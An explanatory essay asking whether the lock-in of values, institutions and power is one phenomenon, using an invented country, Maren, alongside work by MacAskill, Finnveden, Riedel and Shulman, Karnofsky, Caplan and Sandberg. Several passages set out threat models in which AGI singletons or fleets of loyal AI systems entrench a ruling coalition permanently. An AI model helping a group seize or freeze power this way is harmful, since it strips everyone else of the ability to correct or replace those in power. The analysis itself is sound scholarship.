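# Is Lock-in One Phenomenon or Several? The Freezing of Values, Institutions and Power

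## What is meant by the lock-in of values, institutions and power?

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of that future is far less open than before. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on the subject, compares present-day society to hot glass, which can still take many shapes but may cool and become much harder to change. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Crooked Timber's critical reading of the book, points out that a key strain of his argument rests on three contentious claims: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to run from “early plasticity” to “later rigidity”.

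Much of the literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, and all failed, but several writers think that rulers with AGI might succeed. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, takes lock-in to mean that key things about society stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. His examples are who is in power and which religions or ideologies are dominant. Other writers add constitutions and forms of government.

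An invented country, Maren, illustrates how values, institutions and power differ. Nine families won a civil war there, and their heads now sit on a Council that fills its own vacancies. A written charter sets out how the Council, the courts and the five provinces deal with one another, and changing any article requires every province's consent. Schools and temples teach that loyalty to one's elders comes before all other duties.

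Any of the three could become fixed. Maren has a power lock-in if the nine families, or their chosen successors, keep the ability to decide what happens, whatever they decide. It has an institutional lock-in if its courts, provinces and offices keep their form and hardly anyone can replace or amend them, whoever holds the offices. It has a value lock-in if the values that guide those who shape the country can no longer change beyond a narrow range. For example, later generations might dispute which elders deserve the most loyalty, but never whether loyalty comes first.

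The three kinds of lock-in can overlap. The Council is both a group of people and an office under the charter. If the charter reserves the nine seats for the nine families, anyone who wants to remove the families has to amend the charter, so locking in the charter also locks in who rules. If the charter provides only for a Council of nine, the families can lose their seats while the Council remains.

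### Four definitions

The narrowest definition in use comes from *Value lock-in notes* (2021), in which the physicist Jess Riedel argues that an AGI with stable goals could fix those goals permanently. Riedel starts from a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI singleton exists and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in, and the lock-in is global if it extends to all life that originated on Earth. Maren would not qualify, because its Council has neighbours and its councillors are mortal. Riedel's definition treats only values as locked in; it assumes a supreme power and leaves out courts, provinces and charters.

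Toby Ord (2020) takes a much broader view in *The precipice*. He sorts existential catastrophes, meaning losses of humanity's long-term potential, by which aspects of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form, of which he distinguishes three kinds. In the last case, he writes, key aspects of the civilisation's future become “almost impossible to change”. A ruling group, a constitution and a public morality can all be key aspects in this sense, so Ord's wording covers the lock-in of power, institutions and values.

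Ord's definition does not specify who must find the change almost impossible. Suppose that Maren's Council could abolish the duty of loyalty to elders by a show of hands at its next sitting, but that no councillor would ever consider it. The creed is almost impossible for a farmer in the provinces to change, while the Council could change it in an afternoon. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's definition for this reason in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the longest treatment of the subject. Anyone who applies the definition has to say which beings have which options, and that is often hard, especially where someone has created beings that dislike certain changes. The difficulty varies across the three kinds of lock-in. The definition suits a charter well, since an amendment rule states who can change what. It suits a ruling group once one names the people who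 would like to be rid of it. It works badly for values, because inability to drop their convictions is not usually why people keep them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speak of uncertainty instead. On their definition an important feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if two things hold:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
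- after that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and in particular far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign. This observer knows far more than any human and has watched millions of similar civilisations, but still has to treat the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. An ordinary person can therefore be uncertain about how stable an institution is. To think it 50 per cent likely that an institution is very stable is to think there is an even chance that the observer would give it a high probability of lasting for a very long time.

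Suppose that on the eve of Maren's civil war the observer gave each of three factions an equal chance of ruling in the distant future, and that the day after the war the observer gives the nine families a 95 per cent chance. The war was then a power lock-in, even if nobody in Maren noticed. The forecast for the charter might narrow only forty years later, when the provinces obtain their veto, and the forecast for public morality might still be wide open. The definition doesn't require the forecasts for different features to narrow at the same time. A lock-in may also have no sharp date, since, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow, a society could become more stable gradually over hundreds of years.

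This definition is so general that “feature” can stand for almost anything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count human extinction as a lock-in event, though it leaves no values, no institutions and nobody in power. Another of their examples is a set of independent groups that send out waves of space colonists in different directions, after which global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. A definition that covers both extinction and a change of dynasty can also cover rulers, charters and creeds, but it gives no reason to think that they have anything else in common. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also admit that they cannot separate a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and remains open to changing its mind, because uncertainty is low in both cases.

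Formation Research, a young nonprofit that works on the risks of lock-in, uses a plainer definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in if it stays stable for a long time, within error bounds that the investigator sets case by case. The Great Wall of China qualifies, although some of its bricks have moved. This definition is easier to apply to the past because it needs no all-seeing observer. It also classifies some cases differently. A charter that stood for two thousand years and then collapsed was locked in for those two thousand years, whereas an observer who had foreseen the collapse would never have called it locked in. The three kinds of lock-in are not equally easy to measure. An investigator can read the text of a charter, but whether the ninth generation of a family is still “the same group” depends on the error bounds, and values require a measurable proxy, such as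 what people report about themselves.

### Change within limits

A society can be stable even while much about it changes. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers defining a locked-in state as any state of society that persists with high probability. Under a strict reading of "persists", this definition excludes a society that can never escape a cycle of boom and bust, because its condition changes from year to year. A looser reading would include societies that nobody would call locked in. In a footnote to the version of the essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill gives the example of a common-sense utopia that lasts for thousands of years, which counts as one persisting state if it is described coarsely enough, however free and varied life in it may be.

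The same notes model lock-in with a Markov process, in which a system moves from state to state and the chance of each move depends only on its current state. Lock-in in the strict sense is an absorbing state, which the system, once there, stays in with probability 1. The model needs a slight extension to cover the boom-and-bust society, which keeps moving among a set of states but never leaves the set. Life inside such a society is still eventful, so only someone who compares the set with all the states that were once reachable can tell that the society's options have narrowed.

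How fixed Maren looks therefore depends on how finely we describe it. Its councillors may quarrel and its tax rates may change, but both stay within the same range. Some features are also stable against everything except one approved source of change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every pressure except democratic voting or moral reflection. If Maren's charter worked this way, a very rigid institution would exist to let values change, and the country would have a locked-in charter and open values.

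### MacAskill's objection to the word

By 2025 MacAskill had become much less fond of the term "lock-in". He argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that it is hard to define usefully as anything other than a strong form of predictable path dependence. A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on which early events happened to occur. He also objects that "lock-in" suggests a state from which nobody can escape, and so misses some of the cases he considers central, in which those in power could change their views and alter society but never will. Maren's Council, with its unused show of hands, is such a case. He still calls Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition the best he knows, but observes that it makes lock-in basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary between that and smaller amounts, because the definition does not specify how much uncertainty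 is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". A footnote in *Better Futures* adds that the term "caused a lot of confusion" in drafts of the essay and can lead people to underestimate how much they might achieve by changing the course of the future.

MacAskill's replacement is "persistent path-dependence". An effect has this property if it meets three conditions. It could easily have failed to occur. It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it should change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. He designed these conditions to answer sceptics who hold that the effects of present actions, except for extinction, "wash out", so that after some time they make no predictable difference to how good the world is.

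The change of term shifts attention from features that persist to effects that persist, since an effect can outlast the feature that produced it. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon, the single power with uncontested dominance, after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. In either case the form of government might change dramatically over the following ages, but the outcome of the contest could still affect the expected value of the far future. In Maren's case, even if the nine families, the charter and the cult of elders had all vanished, the civil war might matter for ever if the country that came after them was better or worse because of who had won.

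Path dependence also comes in degrees. MacAskill roughly estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly through developments other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This personal estimate is not broken down into values, institutions and power, and it could not be, because it measures only how good or bad the future may turn out to be. A ruler or a constitution matters to the estimate only through its consequences for that value. MacAskill writes that the persistence of values matters much more to him than whether a particular individual or regime survives.

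### Power inside the definition of value lock-in

A definition of value lock-in has to specify whose values are locked in. *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define “global value lock-in” more exactly. It happens at a given time if, before then, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The lock-in need not be permanent; a few million years is enough if it substantially affects how good the future is.

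Under this definition, only the values of people with power count. If all the farmers of Maren stopped believing in loyalty to elders, the country's values would still be locked in as long as the farmers stayed powerless and the Council went on believing. The lock-in would end if the Council alone stopped believing. Nobody can therefore establish that values are locked in without first finding out who has power.

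In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to MacAskill's 2022 book, the economist Robin Hanson argued that MacAskill must be supposing that some power keeps its values stable, takes over and imposes its will everywhere for ever. Hanson thought only one of MacAskill's scenarios was even remotely capable of producing this, Bostrom's picture of an AI that improves itself explosively and overtakes everyone else (“foom”), and he was sceptical of it. He added that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Hanson's reading is fair under Riedel's definition of lock-in, which begins with a singleton.

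It does not hold for global value lock-in, which can occur without any single ruler. Many powerful actors may fight and replace one another, as long as each newcomer's values come from the same small subset. Karnofsky describes a future roughly like this, which he attributes to an earlier criticism on Hanson's blog. In it, military competition continues indefinitely, and the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings come to populate most of the galaxy. Nobody chooses this result, and no single group has to stay in power. Karnofsky classes it as “predictable competitive dynamics”, separate from the “full discretionary lock-in” in which a government fixes whatever it likes. But it meets both conditions of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman if the competition leaves no powerful actor likely to adopt other values.

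So the definition of value lock-in refers to power but does not require power to be locked in. Power lock-in does not require value lock-in either. MacAskill notes that even under a global dictatorship the range of possible futures could in principle stay open, since the dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on his values, although MacAskill thinks both are less likely than they would otherwise be. Likewise, fixing an institution's charter does not by definition fix what its officers believe.

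The definitions leave open whether lock-in of values, lock-in of institutions and lock-in of power have more in common than the name. The same events, such as deaths, conquests and inventions, may have kept rulers, constitutions and moralities from lasting, and one process may be able to hold all three in place. Or each may freeze for its own reasons, in which case a remedy for one might not help with the others.

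## What would make lock-in one phenomenon rather than several?

A writer who calls the lock-in of values, institutions and power one phenomenon may be making any of five claims:

- The outcome is the same, in that the future becomes far less open than before.
- The cause is the same, so that one event or condition brings on all three.
- The sustaining mechanism is the same, meaning that a single process actively keeps rulers, rules and values in place.
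- The three regularly occur together, and a society with one of them usually has the others.
- The same remedy prevents or undoes all three.

The claim about outcome follows from the definition of lock-in, but it implies very little. Ice, a wreck and a hostile fleet can each close a port to ships, but reopening it takes a thaw in the first case, a salvage crew in the second and a peace treaty in the third.

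Maren's civil war could have caused all three kinds of lock-in even if a different mechanism now sustains each one. Suppose the war gave the nine families their seats, led the victors to write the charter, and left a frightened population attached to loyalty and order. Afterwards, the families keep their seats because the Council fills its own vacancies, the charter stays unchanged because any province can veto an amendment, and the creed survives because teachers pass it on. A reformer who secured free elections to the Council would still face the provincial veto and the creed taught in schools.

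Suppose instead that the families, the charter and the creed have unrelated origins, but the Council employs informers to report anyone who plots against the families, campaigns for an amendment or teaches a rival morality. One mechanism then sustains all three, though they have no common cause. The three need not occur together elsewhere. A neighbouring king may use informers only to protect his throne, and a nearby theocracy only to protect doctrine.

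Frozen values, institutions and power may regularly occur together without being one phenomenon. Each kind of lock-in may make the next more likely, as when secure rulers protect a charter that funds schools that teach obedience. The pattern may also come from how historians find their cases. If only societies with all three had left archives, historians would always find the three together, however independently they varied elsewhere. A shared remedy wouldn't show that they are one phenomenon either, since a foreign conquest might remove ruling families, charter and creed at once even if they had nothing else in common.

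### An analogy with fever

Fever has many causes, including influenza, malaria, infected wounds, some cancers and some drugs. Whatever the cause, doctors detect it with a thermometer, and paracetamol often lowers it. Paracetamol can do this because the causes all set off chemical signals that lead the brain to raise the body's target temperature, and the drug interferes with those signals. It doesn't affect the malaria parasite, so someone with malaria also needs a treatment specific to malaria.

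Heatstroke can give the same thermometer reading as a fever, but the body's target temperature is normal and the body cannot get rid of heat fast enough. Paracetamol doesn't help, and the patient needs cooling. A doctor who relied on the thermometer alone would classify the two conditions as one and choose the wrong treatment for one of them.

When an observer's forecast for the far future narrows, that doesn't show whether fixed rulers, charters and creeds have a common mechanism, just as a high temperature doesn't show what caused it. Influenza and malaria begin differently but share a later step that one treatment can reach, while fever and heatstroke share little beyond the high temperature. The forms of lock-in could resemble either pair.

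### Boyd's clusters

Philosophers of science call a category a natural kind if scientists can study some of its members and draw reliable conclusions about the rest. Gold is the usual example, while things that weigh more than a kilogram are not a natural kind. In biology and psychology, the dominant account is the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters. According to Taylor (2018) in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, the theory holds that members of a kind tend to share a large set of properties produced by a mechanism. The mechanism explains why the properties occur together and why what is true of some members is probably true of others. Boyd also required that the properties be useful for generalisation, prediction and explanation in the relevant science.

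Boyd wanted to answer the worry that people, rather than nature, decide what belongs to a category with blurred edges. A shared mechanism gives such a category a basis in the world. It also gives a rule for revising categories, which Onishi and Serpico (2021) illustrate with examples from psychiatry in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*. If researchers found that two kinds of mechanism underlie schizophrenia, they should split it into two disorders, and if they found that one kind underlies both major and minor depression, they should combine them.

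There are two ways to apply Boyd's account to lock-in. Fixed rulers, fixed charters and fixed creeds might be members of one kind, as sparrows and eagles are both birds. They would then have to share many properties and be produced by the same type of mechanism, but no society would need to have more than one of them. Evidence that rulers and creeds persist in similar ways supports this reading. Alternatively, the three might be signs of a single condition, a "frozen society", as rash, cough and high temperature are signs of measles. They would then have to occur together, but they would not need to resemble one another. Evidence that rulers and creeds persist in the same countries supports this second reading. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026) defends its medical counterpart, arguing that the process underlying a disease is a mechanism that explains why symptoms, biological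 signature, response to treatment and prognosis tend to go together.

A frozen society would not need a single cause to count as a kind. Boyd allowed a homeostatic mechanism to consist of several causes, inside or outside the thing itself. In species, the model for kinds of this sort, having one property tends to favour having another. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* treats depression as a cluster of features rather than as the common cause of its symptoms. Sleeplessness, for instance, may bring fatigue, and fatigue may bring poor concentration. If rulers, rules and values supported one another in this way, the frozen society could be a kind even if no single cause had frozen it.

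Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, describe a looser standard. They distinguish kinds that rest on networks of mutually reinforcing mechanisms from "practical kinds", which people define because they are useful and which need no shared causal process. They think psychiatry should aim for more than practical kinds if it wants to tie disorders to their causes. Lock-in may well be a practical kind already, a convenient heading for things that people who care about the distant future want to watch.

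### Machery on concepts

The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Doing without Concepts* (2009), used the same approach to break up a category that most psychologists took for granted. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, he defines a concept of dogs as the body of information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most higher thinking, such as sorting, reasoning and understanding speech. Machery holds that people have several such bodies of information. Prototypes record what dogs are typically like, exemplars record particular dogs, and theories record why dogs behave as they do. He accepts each of these as a natural kind, but he finds that they have too little in common for the general notion of a concept to support non-trivial scientific generalisations. He concludes that psychologists should give up the notion.

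Daniel Weiskopf, one of Machery's main opponents, replied that all concepts do share important properties. They can combine, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon", and they are all in long-term memory. Machery granted both points but thought that prototypes, exemplars and theories probably do different jobs in combination and follow different rules for storage and retrieval. Taylor attributes the deadlock to Weiskopf accepting coarse similarities as enough for a kind while Machery demands fine ones. Boyd's theory cannot settle the matter because it does not specify how many shared properties count as a "large" number or how finely to describe them. Taylor concludes that concepts are neither determinately a natural kind nor determinately not one.

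The same dispute can arise over lock-in. "It resists change" is true of Maren's families, charter and creed, just as "it is in long-term memory" is true of every concept. Machery would point out that each resists change in a different way. Anyone who wants to treat lock-in as one kind has to find a generalisation that is true of all three, does not follow from the definition of lock-in, and is not equally true of everything else.

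One candidate concerns the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something which has lasted until now will end. If the hazard rate fell with age for rulers, charters and creeds alike, that would be informative but poor evidence of a shared mechanism, because a mix of fragile and durable cases can produce the same pattern in any group, including restaurants and marriages. Suppose half of a group of charters have a 10 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half a 1 per cent chance. The average hazard rate starts at 5.5 per cent. After twenty years most of the fragile charters have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 2.2 per cent, although no individual charter has become less likely to end.

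Machery's conclusion is disputed. The reviewer of *Doing Without Concepts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought his discussion was rich but fell far short of supporting it. Löhr, in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, objects that Machery reaches it partly by assuming that psychologists should tell kinds apart by the type of content in memory. Dividing lock-in into values, institutions and power rests on a similar assumption, because it sorts cases by what has become fixed. One could instead sort them by how they stay fixed, for example through force, lack of rivals or willing agreement. A dictatorship and an official religion that both depend on the police would then belong together, while a popular constitution and a despised one would not. So even if Machery's argument applied to lock-in, it would not establish that values, institutions and power are the right way to divide it.

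### What dissociation can show

A dissociation here is a case in which one of the three (values, institutions or power) is fixed while another keeps changing. The method comes from neuropsychology. If one patient understands speech but can barely produce it, and another speaks fluently but understands little, then the two abilities depend at least partly on different parts of the brain. For lock-in, the corresponding evidence would be one society that kept its rulers while its values changed and another that kept its values while its rulers changed.

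Such a pair would refute the claim that either kind of lock-in guarantees the other. It would also show that whatever kept the rulers in place in one society was not enough to keep its values in place. But the two kinds of lock-in could still share a cause, just as the two patients may both have had strokes that damaged different areas of the brain.

An invented example shows how often effects of a common cause can occur without each other. Suppose that 200 of a thousand societies have lost most of their forces for change, meaning the things that regularly upset rulers, rules and values. In each of these 200, the rulers have a 50 per cent chance of becoming fixed, and the values independently have the same chance. In the other 800, each chance is only 2 per cent. On average, 116 societies will end up with fixed rulers, 100 of them among the 200, but only about 50 of the 116 will also have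 fixed values. More than half of the power lock-ins are therefore dissociations, with fixed rulers but not fixed values, even though most of them arose in societies that had lost most of their forces for change.

These figures still show the effect of the common cause. Values are fixed in about 12 per cent of all the societies, but in 43 per cent of those with fixed rulers. So a historian who finds that rulers sometimes outlast values, and values sometimes outlast rulers, should also compare these two rates. Even a large gap would not prove a common cause, since fixed rulers might have fixed the values.

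We learn more about what sustains each lock-in by removing a suspected mechanism. If Maren disbanded its informers and the families fell within ten years while the creed survived unchanged, the informers had probably been protecting the families, and the creed had not depended on the informers. If both fell, either the informers had sustained both or the fall of the families had brought down the creed. The order of events might help show which.

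### The objection from abstraction

Boyd's approach assumes that researchers can tell when two mechanisms are of the same type. In 2009 the philosopher Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention always plays some part in that judgment. Onishi and Serpico divide his argument into three problems, all of which apply to lock-in.

It can be hard to decide what counts as part of a mechanism. Maren's Council might not survive if its neighbours were strong. If we count their weakness as part of both the mechanism that keeps the Council in place and the one that protects the charter, the two mechanisms overlap. They overlap less if we treat that weakness as a background condition.

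Causes, mechanisms and clusters of properties need not match one to one. In Craver's medical examples, different original causes can lead to the same cluster of symptoms in HIV infection, while in late syphilis one original cause can work through different mechanisms and produce different clusters. Doctors may classify diseases by original cause when they want to prevent them and by the mechanism now at work when they want to treat them. Similarly, if one civil war had given Maren three separately sustained lock-ins, people hoping to prevent the next such war would have reason to lump them together, while people trying to reform Maren would have reason to split them.

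The most serious problem in deciding whether lock-in is one phenomenon is how abstractly to describe it. The Council's way of filling vacancies has little in common with a school curriculum when both are described in detail, but both can be described as processes that replace lost parts with similar ones. So can the healing of skin, and a sufficiently abstract description can unite almost anything. Enough detail, however, would split not only lock-in as a whole but also "power lock-in", because a family that rules by bribery and a party that rules by terror would have different mechanisms. Anyone who splits lock-in into three because the details differ therefore has to explain why the splitting should stop at three.

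"Loss of forces for change" is a very abstract description. It covers the end of conquest, rebellion and disturbing new ideas, and it names no sustaining mechanism, since the absence of a threat is not a process that keeps anything in place. That need not disqualify it. Onishi and Serpico report Matthew Slater's point that many scientifically important categories, such as elementary particles, are stable although no homeostatic mechanism plausibly maintains them. But Onishi and Serpico also argue that stability alone cannot justify all the inferences scientists make, some of which require knowledge of an underlying process. Someone who knows only that Maren has been stable can expect more of the same while conditions last, but would have to know what the stability depends on to forecast what would happen if a new religion arrived or an empire rose next door.

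A model of lock-in can be abstract and still be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, scientists use minimal models to capture something basic about a broad class of mechanisms that have no parts or activities in common. But a minimal model of lock-in is useful only if it could turn out wrong. If a "force for change" is whatever would have ended a regime or a creed, then saying that one lasted because the forces for change were gone means only that it lasted because nothing ended it. The explanation gains content when its defender lists the forces in advance, such as death, conquest, rebellion, new technology and argument, and specifies whether each one upsets values, institutions or power.

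When yearly risks, or hazard rates, are small and independent, they roughly add up, and if they stay constant the expected lifetime is one divided by their sum. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a conquest that would end the families' rule, the charter and the creed together. The families also face a yearly risk of 2 per cent from rebellion, the charter 1 per cent from amendment, and the creed 3 per cent from argument. The following table shows the expected lifetimes.

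| Feature of Maren | Yearly risk with conquest | Expected lifetime | Yearly risk without conquest | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of the nine families | 3% | 33 years | 2% | 50 years |
| Charter | 2% | 50 years | 1% | 100 years |
| Creed | 4% | 25 years | 3% | 33 years |

The end of conquest lengthens all three lifetimes, so it is a shared cause of greater stability. It doubles the charter's lifetime but lengthens the creed's by only a third. It locks in none of them, because each still faces a danger of its own.

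An account of this form makes testable predictions. Countries safe from conquest should keep their rulers, constitutions and moralities longer than similar countries exposed to it, and the gain should be greatest for whichever of the three faces the fewest other threats. If moralities changed just as fast in the safe countries, conquest would not act on all three, and its disappearance could help explain only the persistence of rulers and constitutions.

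## Do all three freeze because the same forces for change disappear?

The best argument for treating the lock-in of values, institutions and power as one phenomenon starts with how short-lived all three have been. Rulers die or lose wars, constitutions fall with the regimes that wrote them, and each generation drops part of its parents' morality. If a handful of recurring events caused most of this change, and technology could end those events, then rulers, constitutions and moralities would all last much longer for the same reason. We can call this the common-mechanism argument, although the mechanism is only the loss of whatever used to cause change.

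Several writers on AI supply premises for answering yes, though none of them set out to show that values, institutions and power freeze together. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give four reasons why the governments of sovereign states have failed to last: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological and social change, and internal rebellion. They warn that the list is incomplete and its items overlap, and they use it only to show that past upheaval is weak evidence against future stability. MacAskill makes the same point in his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* with the example of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

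MacAskill groups the developments that might end the upheaval under two headings. "Greater control over the future" covers institutions run by AI, immortality, the design of new people and minds, and the ability to edit one's own beliefs. "Less disruption" covers extreme technological progress, a global concentration of power, and weapons that permanently favour the defender. Most of the developments under greater control are tools someone could use to hold a feature in place, so they are sustaining mechanisms rather than losses of a force for change. Immortality is the exception, because it removes death, which is itself a force for change.

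Besides ageing and death, Karnofsky names four other sources of change: other changes in the population, "chaos" (a government's limited ability to see and control what goes on in its territory), natural events such as shifts in climate, and the wish of most modern governments to improve people's lives. He thinks advanced technology could reduce all of these. He considers competition between societies the source of change that technology is least likely to remove.

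The lists differ, but for the common-mechanism argument the exact entries matter less than whether each force has upset values, institutions and rulers alike.

### What the four forces have upset

Invasion is the most obvious kind of foreign intervention. Hitler's Reich, which he meant to last a thousand years, ended after twelve when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire was about a century old when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. A conqueror can dismiss a government in a day and replace its courts and offices within a few years. The effect on values depends on who the conqueror is. Spain brought a new religion to Mexico, but a medieval prince who seized a neighbour's duchy usually shared the religion and much of the morality of the duke he replaced.

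Foreigners can also change a country without invading it. Japan's government had almost eliminated guns while the country was isolated, but took them up again after a US fleet arrived in 1853, presumably from fear of well-armed outsiders. The economist Bryan Caplan describes a subtler influence in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Soviet officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and the highest officials, who travelled most, lost faith in their own system. This influence changed values first, and rulers and institutions afterwards.

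A world government would end both foreign invasion and the influence of foreign examples. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill adds a way to end conquest without a world government. If defence became permanently much easier than attack, as it might between star systems, no state could conquer another. Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage only for a time. A permanent advantage would protect rulers and constitutions from foreign armies, but their subjects could still hear about foreigners, envy them and imitate them, so it would do more to freeze power than values.

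Karnofsky doubts that competition will end, but he sees two ways it could. Whoever first automates science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, or the major powers, aware of that danger, might agree to divide the galaxy among themselves. Either development could end the threat of attack.

Death removes rulers directly. It affects institutions only through what successors do, since constitutions don't age. It affects values because new leaders have their own views and each generation of citizens replaces the last. Medicine might one day stop ageing in humans, and AI systems need not age. As Karnofsky notes, a population that didn't age or die might soon fill the space available to it, after which few newcomers would arrive to change its composition.

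New technology has often changed institutions and values together. Farming led people to live close together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. Printing played a significant part in the spread of Protestantism. Inventions of this kind would stop at technological maturity, when nothing major is left to invent. In the Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that technology might lose its importance sooner. Once a single coalition dominates and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, an invention is unlikely to give a powerless faction enough advantage to overthrow it. This is a good reason to expect the coalition to keep its power, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep its beliefs, because a new medium like the printing press can also change the minds of people inside the coalition.

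A coup may only replace one general with another, while a revolution may also bring a new constitution and a new public creed. Some rebellions succeed because the army or the police join in or stand aside, and others succeed even though the regime's supporters fight back. AI systems loyal to the regime could take over the work of soldiers and police, leaving no essential supporters to defect. A regime that was strong enough would also defeat rebels who didn't rely on defections. Both advantages protect the rulers and whatever rules they choose to enforce, but neither affects whether the rulers change their minds.

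A passage in George Orwell's *1984*, which Caplan's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic takes as a starting point, lists only four ways a ruling group can fall: conquest, a revolt of the masses, a discontented middle group, or loss of its own self-confidence and willingness to govern. Rulers can meet the first three with force, but the fourth is a change in what they themselves believe. Caplan therefore thinks that better surveillance of the public would have done little to prolong totalitarian regimes. In his view, they could already keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main danger came from secret sceptics inside the party.

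### Caplan and Sandberg on succession

Writers have offered more evidence about death than about any other force for change, and they seem to disagree sharply about how much it matters. Caplan thinks it mattered a great deal in the Soviet Union and China. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, with no serious internal threat to their power, and the large changes came under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The men who removed him stopped public discussion of the Party's mistakes but did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 the Party appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, aged 54, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, after Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping greatly reduced the role of Maoist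 ideology and in effect privatised farming.

Caplan argues that the two systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems didn't work. He says communist rule was most secure when its results were worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), he concludes that “succession is the key to longevity”. He admits that he has few observations, since the Soviet bloc's collapse was so interconnected that he counts it as basically one data point.

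In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), the historian Joseph Torigian accepts that the successions after Stalin and Mao brought more reform-minded leaders to power, but he disputes the conventional explanation of how those leaders won. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), he says that from Mao's dealings with his deputy Liu Shaoqi to the 1980s, the difficulty in Chinese politics was staying on good terms with a suspicious top leader who kept changing his mind, rather than competing policy platforms. If Torigian is right, a succession changes a country's values partly by accident, because the winner brings his opinions with him but prevails for other reasons. Another succession might as easily have produced a hardliner.

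Caplan's evidence is mostly about ideology. China remained a dictatorship under the same party after Mao died. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that most changes of leader create an opening for regime change, but that a dictator's death in office tends to leave the autocratic system in place. The political scientist Myron Rush had argued in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship cycles between stable rule and succession crisis, and that the crisis ends either in a settlement or in the dissolution of the political system. The two accounts are compatible if dissolution is rare.

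Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how much longer dictators would rule if they didn't age. He described his answer in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). Using a database of political leaders, he fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard statistical method, to estimate how age affects the risk of losing power. Authoritarian leaders ruled for about twelve years on average, and he estimated that without ageing they would have ruled for about four more.

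Few dictators die peacefully at home. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he gets rid of his rivals, stays fairly low for a time, and then climbs slowly, partly because he is ageing. Throughout his rule, the people most likely to remove him are the ambitious men around him. If the risk were constant, an average reign of twelve years would mean a yearly risk of about 8.3 per cent, and an average of sixteen years without ageing would mean about 6.3 per cent. On this rough estimate, ageing accounts for about a quarter of the danger to a dictator's rule.

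Sandberg's figure calls for caution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cited the results as forthcoming in 2023, but no published version appears to have followed, so readers can't check which leaders he counted or how wide his margin of error is. The figure is also an average, so a gain of four years could mean that one dictator in a hundred gains four centuries and the rest gain nothing. That one dictator would matter more for lock-in than the other ninety-nine. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan puts the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be in charge of Russia at 80 per cent. Sandberg disagrees, but an average over all dictators doesn't settle the point, because Stalin was far from average.

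Caplan and Sandberg, though, address mostly different questions. Caplan describes what happens to a regime's ideology when a leader is replaced, and Sandberg estimates how long a leader would stay in power if he did not age. Both can be right, because death may be a minor threat to a ruler's tenure and still be the main occasion on which a dictatorship's values change. In that case, abolishing ageing would freeze values more than power.

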